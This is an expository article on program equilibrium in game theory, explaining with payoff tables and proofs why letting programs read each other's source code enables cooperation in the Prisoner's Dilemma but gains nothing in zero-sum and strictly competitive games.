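# Program equilibrium in strictly competitive games and the limits of source-code transparency

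## Games, guaranteed payoffs and programs that read each other

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's source code and then chooses an action on its own player's behalf. Players with open programs can reach agreements that hidden programs would not support, even in a game played only once, with no court to enforce promises and no later round for revenge.

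The idea of programs that read each other began as a puzzle about rational choice. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's source code, and researchers now apply the same model to AI systems that might inspect each other. Reading the other's code doesn't help when whatever benefits one player hurts the other, because the two have nothing to agree on and each gets only what careful play would have secured anyway. Some players fall between that extreme and ordinary self-interest, in that they would give up some of their own payoff to reduce the other's. For them, the benefit of reading depends on how much they would give up.

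### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

A payoff table sets out a game in full: the actions open to each player, and what each player receives under every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call traditional, the table looks like this, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

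| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs, usually called the temptation (5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). The numbers don't have to stand for money or freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that players with any goals, selfish or not, can face the same dilemma.

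In this prisoner's dilemma, if player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives player 1 more in both cases, and the same holds for player 2. Two players who each reason correctly therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to defection and get 5.

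Players may also leave the choice to chance. A mixed strategy is a choice of action by chance, with stated probabilities, such as "cooperate with probability one half". Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and player 2, independently, with probability $q$. Weighting the four cells of the table by how often each occurs gives player 1 an expected payoff of

$$3pq + 0\cdot p(1-q) + 5(1-p)q + 1\cdot(1-p)(1-q) \;=\; 1 - p + 4q - pq.$$

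Player 2's expected payoff is the same expression with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Increasing $p$ always lowers player 1's expected payoff, and increasing $q$ always raises it. By symmetry, a player who cooperates more lowers their own expected payoff and raises the other's.

Most of the later argument depends on a player's guaranteed payoff, which is the expected payoff that the player can secure however the other plays. The same formula gives its value. If player 1 always defects, $p$ is 0 and the formula becomes $1 + 4q$, which is never below 1. If player 2 always defects, $q$ is 0 and player 1 gets $1 - p$, which is never above 1. Player 1 can therefore guarantee 1, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the most a player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold that player to in every two-player game with finitely many actions, provided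 that the players may use mixed strategies. Without mixed strategies, this equality can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who settles on a single move guarantees only −1, because an opponent who knows the move can beat it. Picking each move with probability one third guarantees an average of 0. Game theorists also call the guaranteed payoff the threat point, because it is the worst that the other player can credibly threaten.

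### Programs in place of actions

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Neither player can change their program after submitting it, and both programs must eventually produce an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs instead of actions, so neither player can gain by switching programs while the other keeps theirs.

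In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard of the London School of Economics imagined a tournament of masked players who could not recognise one another as individuals but could read one another's code. He credited the game theorist Ken Binmore with suggesting players who wear their own code on their foreheads. The obvious way to exploit such access is to run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, but Howard saw that if both programs do this, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes.

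Howard avoided this problem with a program called MIRROR, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so it doesn't need to predict anything. MIRROR can recognise its own code without containing a complete copy, which would have to include the copy itself, because it stores only half of its text. The first half is instructions, and the second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. MIRROR checks that the opponent's code begins with the quoted text and ends with that text in quotation marks. Howard printed a working 37-line version in BASIC. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in a field of five MIRROR programs and five that always defect, each MIRROR program scores 13 points and each defector 9.

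As the paper went to press, Howard found that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also lists Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 treatment among the forerunners. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the setting its present name and a general theorem. It started from another of von Neumann's ideas, found in a 1945 report on computer design, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

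Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is MIRROR, written in a language that makes self-recognition trivial because every program can refer directly to the two submitted texts. The program cooperates if the two texts are the same and defects otherwise.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each copy compares the texts, finds them equal and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's program detects the mismatch and defects. Player 1's new program then earns 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so any deviation earns at most 1, which is less than 3. Player 1 cannot get the temptation payoff of 5, because player 2's program never cooperates with a text other than its own. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

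A small table shows what has changed. The available strategies are three programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and Tennenholtz's.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tennenholtz's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Tennenholtz's program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The bottom right cell is an equilibrium, since a player who moves away from it loses at least 2. The middle cell, where both programs always defect, is also an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects gets at most 1 whatever program they submit. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise is also a program equilibrium,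 reached by programs that ignore what they read. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't guarantee it.

### The general theorem

Tennenholtz showed that in any game, not just the Prisoner's Dilemma, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least their guaranteed payoff. Game theorists call payoffs that meet the second condition individually rational.

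Cooper and colleagues call a combination of payoffs "feasible" only if the players can produce it with independently chosen mixed strategies. Each player may toss a coin, but they can't share one. Suppose two friends want to meet, and one prefers the cinema while the other prefers the park. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if they meet at the cinema, 1 and 2 if they meet at the park, and 0 each if they miss each other. If they tossed a shared coin to choose the place, they would average 1.5 each. To match that with separate coins, they would have to meet every time, because their payoffs add up to 3 only when they meet. But with separate coins they can be certain of meeting only if both have already settled on the same place, which gives one friend 2 and the other 1. The restriction makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia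 of Philosophy entry, independent mixing already reaches every average of the four outcomes. Taking turns at being exploited would average 2.5 each, which is worse than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

For two players the proof has a constructive half and a short converse. The constructive half goes like this.

1. Choose the payoffs to be sustained, and a mixed strategy for each player that together produce them. Call this pair of strategies the agreement.
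2. For each player, find the strategy of the other player that holds the first to the guaranteed payoff. Call it the punishment.
3. Write one program that contains all of this: both halves of the agreement and both punishments. The program checks whether it is acting for player 1 or player 2, so that one text can serve both.
4. Have the program compare the other player's text with its own. If the texts match, it plays its half of the agreement. If they differ, it plays the punishment.

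If both players submit this program, the texts match and the programs carry out the agreement. If one player submits anything else, the other's program plays a punishment strategy chosen so that the deviator gets no more than the guaranteed payoff. The agreement gives each player at least that much, so neither gains by deviating.

Conversely, every program equilibrium gives each player at least their guaranteed payoff. A player can always submit a program that ignores what it reads and plays the strategy that secures this payoff. Anyone getting less would switch to that program, so the original programs would not be in equilibrium. The payoffs are also feasible, because each program outputs a mixed strategy and the computer draws from each one independently.

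The theorem allows unequal agreements. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time. With $p = \tfrac12$ and $q = 1$, the formula gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4 and player 2 an expected payoff of 1.5. Both payoffs exceed 1, so a program equilibrium sustains the agreement. Player 1 cannot lower the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.4 without changing the program's text, which would trigger the punishment. Player 2 would get only 1 by rejecting the agreement. In the most extreme agreement in player 1's favour, player 1 cooperates one time in three and gets about 4.33, while player 2 gets exactly 1, the same as by rejecting it.

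The theorem describes a large set of possible agreements but does not determine which one the players will reach. This is a weakness in this construction, since both players have to settle on the same text, character for character, before the game begins. Tennenholtz compares the result to the "folk theorems" for repeated games, in which the fear of retaliation in later rounds supports cooperation now. With programs, the same logic works in a single round, because retaliation comes in the same move as the deviation.

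The punishment is also more dependable than most threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't hurt the punisher, because defection is the better reply anyway. In other games it may hurt the punisher badly, and a player who could still choose would be tempted not to punish. A program that a player has already submitted will punish regardless, and its punishing branch never runs as long as both players keep to the agreement.

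### Cooperation without identical text

Howard recognised that a few extra spaces in one copy would make two MIRROR programs defect against each other. Later writers, who call such programs CliqueBots, looked for programs that cooperate more robustly. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

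Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. FairBot's definition supplies the premise, since a proof that the two programs cooperate would make them cooperate. The proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Critch and colleagues obtained the same result for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, as any real program must, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. Cooper and colleagues analyse a third family of programs, which run the other program and respond to what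 it does, with a safeguard against endless simulation.

These programs use a better test than matching text, but they rely on the same two features of the game. Some outcome must give both players more than their guaranteed payoffs, and the punishment must leave a deviator worse off than the agreement would. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both features, since each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and is guaranteed only 1. Reading the other program creates neither feature. It only lets a player make the mutually better outcome conditional on the other's code, so it doesn't help in a game that has no such outcome.

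## Why reading the other program gains nothing when interests are exactly opposed

A zero-sum game is the clearest example of a game in which no outcome is better for both players than another. The two payoffs in every cell of its table add up to zero, so player 1 wins exactly what player 2 loses, and one number per cell describes the whole game. Zero-sum games are the simplest strictly competitive games, in which whatever is better for one player is worse for the other.

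### The value of a zero-sum game

Peres (2011), in *Game Theory, Alive*, introduces these games with Pick-a-hand. A hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right hand. A chooser then picks a hand and keeps what is in it. The table shows the chooser's winnings, which are also the hider's losses.

| | One coin in the left hand | Two coins in the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser picks left** | 1 | 0 |
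| **Chooser picks right** | 0 | 2 |

If neither player uses chance, the chooser cannot guarantee winning any coins, because a hider who knows the choice in advance will leave that hand empty. The hider's best guarantee is to lose at most one coin, by always using the left hand. Where the result falls between 0 and 1 depends on which player better predicts the other.

Mixed strategies close this gap. If the chooser picks the right hand with probability $p$, the chooser's expected winnings are $1-p$ when the hider uses the left hand and $2p$ when the hider uses the right. At $p = \tfrac13$ both equal $\tfrac23$, so the chooser wins two thirds of a coin on average whatever the hider does. A hider who uses the right hand with probability $\tfrac13$ also loses two thirds of a coin on average, whichever hand the chooser picks, so neither player has to keep these probabilities secret.

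Von Neumann's 1928 theorem, known as the minimax theorem, extends this to every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let $A$ be the table of player 1's payoffs, and let $x$ and $y$ be the players' mixed strategies, so that player 1's expected payoff is $x^{\mathsf T}Ay$. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T}Ay \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\mathsf T}Ay \;=\; v.$$

Suppose one player chooses a mixed strategy first and the other replies knowing it. The minimax theorem shows that, when both play optimally, player 1's expected payoff is the same whichever player goes first. This payoff, $v$, is the value of the game. A player whose program openly displays its mixed strategy is in the same position as the player who goes first, so the theorem already settles most of the question about readable programs.

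The left side cannot exceed the middle, because a player does at least as well by replying to a known mixture as by committing to one beforehand. To prove that the two are equal, Peres assumes that a gap exists and derives a contradiction. Subtracting a number inside the gap from every cell produces a game in which player 1 can earn a positive amount against any mixture that player 2 announces, but has no single mixture that earns a positive amount against all of them.

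Each mixture of player 2's gives a list of payoffs, one for each of player 1's actions, which can be treated as a point in space. These points, together with every point at least as high as one of them in each coordinate, form a convex set, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set doesn't contain the origin, because every list has at least one positive entry, so a flat surface separates the two. The coefficients in that surface's equation cannot be negative, and once scaled to add up to 1 they form a mixture for player 1. This mixture earns a positive amount against everything player 2 can do, which contradicts the assumption.

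### Two proofs for programs

The result for programs follows quickly from Tennenholtz's theorem that program equilibria yield exactly those feasible payoffs that give each player at least the guaranteed payoff. In a zero-sum game with value $v$, player 1's guaranteed payoff is $v$ and player 2's is $-v$. Suppose that some program equilibrium pays player 1 an amount $w$. Player 2 then gets $-w$, and the two conditions are

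$$w \ge v \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w \ge -v,$$

which together give $w = v$. Of all the payoff pairs that the theorem might have allowed, only $(v, -v)$ is left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation yields 4 more in total than the two guaranteed payoffs. In a zero-sum game the guaranteed payoffs add up to zero, and so does every outcome.

This derivation relies on Tennenholtz's assumptions that each program reads the other in full and that the language allows programs to compare texts, but a direct proof needs neither assumption.

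1. Player 1 can submit a program that ignores whatever it reads and plays the optimal mixture. By the minimax theorem, it earns at least $v$ on average against every program player 2 might submit, including one designed with full knowledge of it.
2. Player 2 can submit a program that does the same with player 2's optimal mixture, and it loses at most $v$ on average.
3. In an equilibrium player 1 therefore gets at least $v$ and player 2 at least $-v$, since a player getting less would switch to the program that ignores its input.
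4. The payoffs add up to zero, so player 1 gets exactly $v$ and player 2 exactly $-v$.

An equilibrium exists because the two programs that ignore their input form one. The four steps don't depend on the programming language or on how much either program learns about the other. The proof still works if only one program can read the other, if both see only fragments, or if they search for proofs about each other, as FairBot does. For players who don't randomise, Duclaux and colleagues likewise prove that equilibria of the original game remain program equilibria at any degree of transparency.

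Shared randomness doesn't help either, although Cooper and colleagues show that it can let programs that simulate each other reach more equilibria. In a zero-sum game, a player who would do worse than $v$ by following the shared randomness can submit a program that ignores it.

In a zero-sum game, a player in equilibrium would not pay even a small fee to read the other's program. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study games in which player 1 can pay a fixed cost $c$ to learn the mixture that player 2's program will play, and then play the best reply to it. They find that this option can benefit both players in some games, for example when player 1 can choose how far to trust player 2. In a zero-sum game, however, player 1 can secure the game's value $v$ without paying, and player 2 can secure $-v$ by submitting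 the optimal mixture, so their equilibrium payoffs add up to at least zero. The payoffs also add up to $-c$ times the probability that player 1 pays, because the fee goes to neither player. That probability must therefore be zero.

Switching from one pair of programs to another can't make both players better off, because the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever actions the programs produce. This is true even if the programs are badly written, don't use randomness, or aren't in equilibrium.

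The stronger claim, that each player gets exactly the value, relies on the first step of the direct proof, where player 2's program can depend on player 1's mixture but not on the action drawn from it in this play. Programs therefore need private randomness, which is generated when the program runs and which the other program cannot predict from the code. They do not need it in games where each player's best strategy is a single action.

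### Matching Pennies

The simplest game that needs private randomness is Matching Pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1 plays tails** | −1 | 1 |

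If player 1 plays heads with probability $p$, their expected payoff is $2p-1$ against heads and $1-2p$ against tails. One is the negative of the other, so the smaller of the two is never above 0, and it reaches 0 only at $p=\tfrac12$. The value of the game is therefore 0, and player 1's only optimal strategy is 50-50. By symmetry, the same holds for player 2. The textbook chapter *Zero-Sum Games* gets the same answer by linear programming, a general method for maximising a quantity under constraints. This method also solves games too large to work out by hand.

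Suppose player 2's program tosses a fair coin and plays the result, and player 1's program reads all of its source code. The code shows that heads and tails are equally likely, but not which will come up, because in Tennenholtz's setting the coin is tossed only after both programs have finished reading. Player 1 therefore earns 0 on average whether it plays heads, tails or any mixture of the two.

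Kovařík and colleagues make the same distinction for rock-paper-scissors. They imagine a robot, Uniform-bot, that uses its own random number generator to pick each move with probability one third. Learning these probabilities is "entirely unhelpful" to an opponent, but one who could foresee the generator's output would win every time. They then suppose the robot's owner instead picks at random among three simpler robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. The overall odds are still one third each, but the random choice is made before the opponent reads the code, so the code reveals the move.

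In Matching Pennies, the most that player 1 can earn on average depends on where player 2's randomness comes from and on what player 1's program can see:

| Source of player 2's randomness | Code hidden | Code readable | Code and future draws readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The program tosses a coin when it runs** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 2 tosses a coin to choose between an always-heads and an always-tails program** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

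When code is hidden, choosing a fixed program at random protects player 2 as well as a private coin does. When code is readable, only the private coin still protects player 2. Under partial transparency, where player 1's program reads the other with probability $r$ and otherwise guesses, it earns $r$ on average against the randomly chosen fixed program and 0 against the private coin. Player 1 would give up any payoff below 1 to foresee how a fair coin lands, but nothing to learn its odds.

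### Programs without private randomness

Many programs that appear to randomise are deterministic. They calculate a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the code and the seed can calculate the same sequence. If the seed is visible, such a program is no safer in Matching Pennies than one that always plays heads.

More elaborate deterministic programs do no better. If player 2 submits a deterministic program that always finishes, player 1 can submit a program that recognises its text, runs it with player 1's own text as the input, and plays the same choice, so the choices match and player 1 wins. Player 2 can beat any deterministic program of player 1's in the same way, but by playing the opposite of its output. In every pair of deterministic programs that finish, the losing player could have won by submitting a different program, so no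 such pair is an equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing only a finite set of deterministic programs and letting the players choose among them at random. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, but its payoffs may differ from the value of the original game. For example, suppose each player may submit an always-heads program, an always-tails program or a reader, which runs the other program and responds to the result. Player 1's reader plays the same as the other program, and player 2's reader plays the opposite. Each player's reader does at least as well as the two fixed programs against anything the opponent can submit, so neither player can do better than to submit a reader. The two readers then simulate each other endlessly, which is the problem Howard foresaw.

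The result now depends on how the rules treat a program that never finishes. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the usual options are to admit only programs that always stop, or to assign a default action to those that don't. If both programs run forever and the default is heads for both players, the pennies match and player 1 wins. If the default is heads for player 1 and tails for player 2, player 2 wins. The default favours one player but cannot make both better off, because the payoffs still add up to zero. If the rules fined both players for an endless run, the game would no longer be zero-sum, since both would want to avoid the fine.

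If the default applies after a time limit, the advantage goes to whoever can calculate for longer. Lewis and Richardson analysed this contest in the 1960s in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that a person determined to be unpredictable could always repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson replied that this requires both sides to finish their calculations. The more the avoider calculates, the more the predictor has to, and vice versa, so there may be no point at which both have done enough. The prediction is right if only the predictor finishes, but a predictor that doesn't finish can only guess. They mention a mixed strategy, run for example on a quantum randomiser, as a separate defence. In Matching Pennies, it works even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

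*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that unlimited computing power doesn't help the deterministic players either. Suppose each player knows the other's code and predicts the other correctly. If player 1, who wants to match, is going to play heads, player 2 foresees this and plays tails, but then player 1 foresees that and plays tails too. No pair of actions fits both predictions. Adding a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't remove the contradiction, because a program that uses the oracle can predict ordinary programs but cannot in general predict another program that uses it. The paper quotes Ken Binmore's observation that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also taking part in the game.

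Their own solution brings back chance through a "reflective oracle", another imaginary device. A program can query it to find out whether some program, which may use the same oracle, has a probability above a certain number of giving a particular output. If the probability exactly equals that number, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed yes or no would be wrong, but an oracle that gives each answer half the time is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time.

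Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use such an oracle to maximise their expected payoff always play a Nash equilibrium, which in Matching Pennies means mixing 50-50. Each call to the oracle produces a separate random answer, so a player can find out the other's odds but not which move the other will make. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach to players who learn over repeated rounds. In Matching Pennies, players who know the game and give little weight to later rounds end up mixing approximately 50-50.

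### What reading gains against a faulty program

A program may have private randomness and still use the wrong odds. Suppose that player 2's program for rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, player 1's possible replies earn

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{paper:}\quad & 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1\\
\text{rock:}\quad & 0.3 - 0.3 = 0\\
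\text{scissors:}\quad & 0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1.
\end{aligned}
$$

A program that reads these odds always plays paper and gains 0.1 a round. A program that ignores its input and picks each move with probability one third earns 0, so the whole 0.1 comes from reading the odds.

Reading the opponent's code also makes the gain safe. Someone who always plays paper without reading the code will lose every round to a program that always plays scissors. A program that reads the code can play paper against this one faulty program and each move with probability one third against everything else, so its expected winnings are never below 0. It also has the advantage from the first round, whereas a player who could only watch the opponent's moves would need about 276 rounds before the expected winnings from always playing paper were twice their standard deviation, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

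The cost of wrong odds depends on the game and on the direction of the error. In another of Peres's examples player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right, with these payoffs to player 1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5 | 1 |

Player 2's best strategy is to play left with probability $\tfrac16$, which loses $\tfrac53$ on average, the value of the game. If player 2's program plays left with probability $\tfrac13$, an opponent that reads it chooses bottom and earns $\tfrac73$, which is $\tfrac23$ more than the value. If the program plays left with probability $\tfrac1{12}$, the opponent chooses top and earns $\tfrac{11}{6}$, which is $\tfrac16$ more. Player 2's extra loss is four times the size of the error when the probability is too high and twice its size when the probability is too low.

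Some errors come from the machine rather than the programmer. Tennenholtz notes that a computer which stores $k$ binary digits can represent a probability only to within $2^{-k}$. With eight digits, a program playing rock-paper-scissors can get no closer to one third for each move than 86/256, 85/256 and 85/256. If it plays rock with probability 86/256, an opponent that reads its code can gain an average of 1/256, or about 0.004, a round by always playing paper.

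*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) proves that Matching Pennies played for $n$ rounds has no Nash equilibrium unless each player has $n$ coin tosses. If both players lack a fraction $\gamma$ of these tosses, they can reach only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than $\gamma$ by switching strategy.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) describes how an opponent exploits such a shortage. In each round, the opponent works out which action the player is more likely to take given the moves so far, and plays the best reply to it. If that action has probability $p$, the reply earns $2p-1$, which is at least the amount by which that round's randomness falls short of a full coin toss. A player whose total randomness is short by a fraction $\varepsilon$ therefore loses at least $\varepsilon$ a round on average. For example,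 a program with nine coin tosses for ten rounds loses an average of at least 0.1 a round to an opponent who knows its strategy.

Fully deterministic programs can lose much more, even to opponents that never see their code. In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Wolfram ran repeated Matching Pennies between finite state machines, simple programs that choose each move from the opponent's past moves. Machines with two internal states have only 22 distinct behaviors. Wolfram made random changes to a ten-state machine, keeping those that didn't lower its score, and arrived at one that eventually wins every round against all 22. It also averages about 0.6 a round against the 956 distinct three-state machines, which played no part in its selection. Against a fair coin it would average 0, as any program would.

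A player with a faulty program can remove the reader's advantage by correcting the odds or, if that isn't possible, can try to hide the code. Kovařík and colleagues expect that a player in a fully adversarial relationship might refuse to share details of a robot's design, or deliberately make the design hard to analyse.

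## Which games the result covers

Payoffs in game theory have no natural unit, so whether they add up to zero depends partly on how they are written down. The forum essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* describes a version of Matching Pennies in which Alice gets 100 if the coins match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. The payoffs add up to 100 in two cells and to 1 in the other two. Dividing Alice's payoffs by 100 and then subtracting 1 makes every cell add up to zero. Alice still ranks all mixed strategies in the same order, so she and Bob are as opposed as the players in the ordinary game.

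Strict competition expresses this opposition without adding one player's payoffs to the other's. A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players move from one pair of mixed strategies to another, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Let $A$ be the table of player 1's payoffs and $B$ the table of player 2's losses, so that player 2's payoffs are $-B$. The condition is that for all mixed strategies $x, x'$ of player 1 and $y, y'$ of player 2,

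$$x^{\mathsf T}Ay - x'^{\mathsf T}Ay' \quad\text{and}\quad x^{\mathsf T}By - x'^{\mathsf T}By'$$

are both positive, both negative or both zero.

Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game with one player's payoffs rescaled and shifted. For some fixed numbers $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu$, player 2 gets $-\lambda a - \mu$ whenever player 1 gets $a$. In the game above, Bob gets $1 - a/100$ whenever Alice gets $a$.

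The result for programs also holds here, because rescaling and shifting a player's payoffs doesn't change which programs that player prefers. In equilibrium, Alice's average payoff is 50 and Bob's is 0.5, whatever their programs can read.

The theorem also gives a quick test for any payoff table in which each player has at least two different payoffs. The test rescales each player's payoffs so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The game is strictly competitive exactly when the two rescaled payoffs add up to 1 in every cell. *General Matching Games* (2025) notes that finding the right scale requires only each player's largest and smallest payoffs.

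### Why the theorem holds

The claim was stated long before it was proved. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) traces it to a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa. Robert Aumann stated it without proof in a 1987 survey, and other textbooks did the same.

The gap may have gone unnoticed because the conclusion is easier to prove when players can use any lottery over outcomes, including one that depends on a shared coin. The possible payoffs then fill the whole region between the outcomes, and if no point in that region is better for both players than another, the region must be a downward-sloping straight line. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* argues this way. The conclusion is also correct for players who toss separate coins, but it is harder to prove because they cannot reach every point in the region, as the example of the friends choosing between the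 cinema and the park shows.

The combinatorial proof by Adler and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Any cell that is best for player 1 is worst for player 2. Otherwise, moving from that cell to player 2's worst cell would hurt player 2 without helping player 1. In the same way, any cell that is worst for player 1 is best for player 2.
2. Rescale $A$ and $B$ so that each runs from 0 to 1. By step 1, both tables now show 1 in player 1's best cell and 0 in player 1's worst cell.
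3. Suppose that the rescaled tables differ somewhere. Pick the cell where the gap between them is largest, and let $a$ be player 1's rescaled payoff there.
4. Let the players mix between the actions that lead to player 1's best cell and those that lead to the worst. As the probability of the "best" actions rises from 0 to 1, player 1's expected payoff moves continuously from 0 to 1, so at some point it equals $a$.
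5. Player 1 is now exactly as well off as in the cell with the largest gap. By strict competition, so is player 2. The average gap under this mixture therefore equals the largest gap in the table.
6. But the mixture sometimes lands on player 1's best cell, where the gap is zero, so the average gap must be smaller than the largest. This is a contradiction, and the two rescaled tables are identical.

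The second proof is algebraic and treats the difference between two expected payoffs as a polynomial in the players' probabilities. This polynomial cannot be factored, so if the two players' polynomials always have the same sign, one must be a constant multiple of the other.

Both proofs assume finitely many actions. Raimondo (2025), in *Strictly competitive games*, extended the theorem to players who choose from a continuous range, such as any number between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues cover every game in which players can mix their strategies and care only about expected payoffs. One of their two proofs reduces the general case to the finite one. Any three pairs of strategies can be treated as a game with three actions for each player. By the 2009 theorem, the three payoff pairs then lie on one downward-sloping line. Two different payoff pairs determine that line, so all the others lie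 on it too.

With infinitely many actions, a zero-sum game may not have a value. Suppose each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mixed strategy one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time, so neither can guarantee anything better than losing. Programs still cannot make both players better off, but the game has no value that each player can guarantee.

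### Opposed rankings are not enough

The definition has to cover mixed strategies. In the game below, whenever one cell is better than another for one player, it is worse for the other player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 plays top with probability $p$ and player 2 plays left with probability $q$. Their expected payoffs are

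$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= pq + 3p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 2p - q - pq,\\
u_2 &= pq + 3(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 2q - p - pq.
\end{aligned}
$$

Raising $p$ always raises $u_1$, and raising $q$ always raises $u_2$. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore top and left, where each player's payoff is 1. This is also the most each player can guarantee. Player 1 gets $3 - 2q \ge 1$ by playing top, and player 2 can hold player 1 to $p \le 1$ by playing left.

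At $p = q = \tfrac12$, however, each player gets

$$1 + 1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = 1.25.$$

Both players can submit a program that tosses a private coin to choose between its two actions if the other program has the same text, and otherwise plays top (for player 1) or left (for player 2). A player who submits any other program gets a payoff of at most 1, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

The gain comes from the two unequal cells, where payoffs total 3 in each, compared with 2 in each equal cell. The players' combined payoff is therefore 2 plus the probability of landing on an unequal cell. Since $u_1 - u_2 = 3(p-q)$, the players get the same amount only if $p = q$, which makes that probability $2p(1-p)$, or at most one half. So 1.25 each is the best equal division that separate coins can produce. With a shared coin, the programs could choose between the two unequal cells, which would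 give each player 1.5 on average. The player who lost the toss would get 0, less than the guaranteed payoff, but could not back out because the program would already be running.

Deterministic programs could not gain anything in this game, because the only two cells that give both players at least 1 give each exactly 1. Adler and colleagues mention that Howard Raiffa defined strict competition by pure outcomes alone in 1953, and they dismiss the resulting broader class of games as "of no interest". But in this game, which meets only Raiffa's definition, programs with private randomness can gain 0.25 for each player.

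If each player gets $d$ in the equal cells, for some $d$ between 0 and 3, the guaranteed payoff is $d$ and mixing 50-50 gives $(2d+3)/4$, a gain of $(3-2d)/4$. The gain shrinks to zero at $d = 1.5$, where the payoffs in every cell add up to 3 and the game is strictly competitive.

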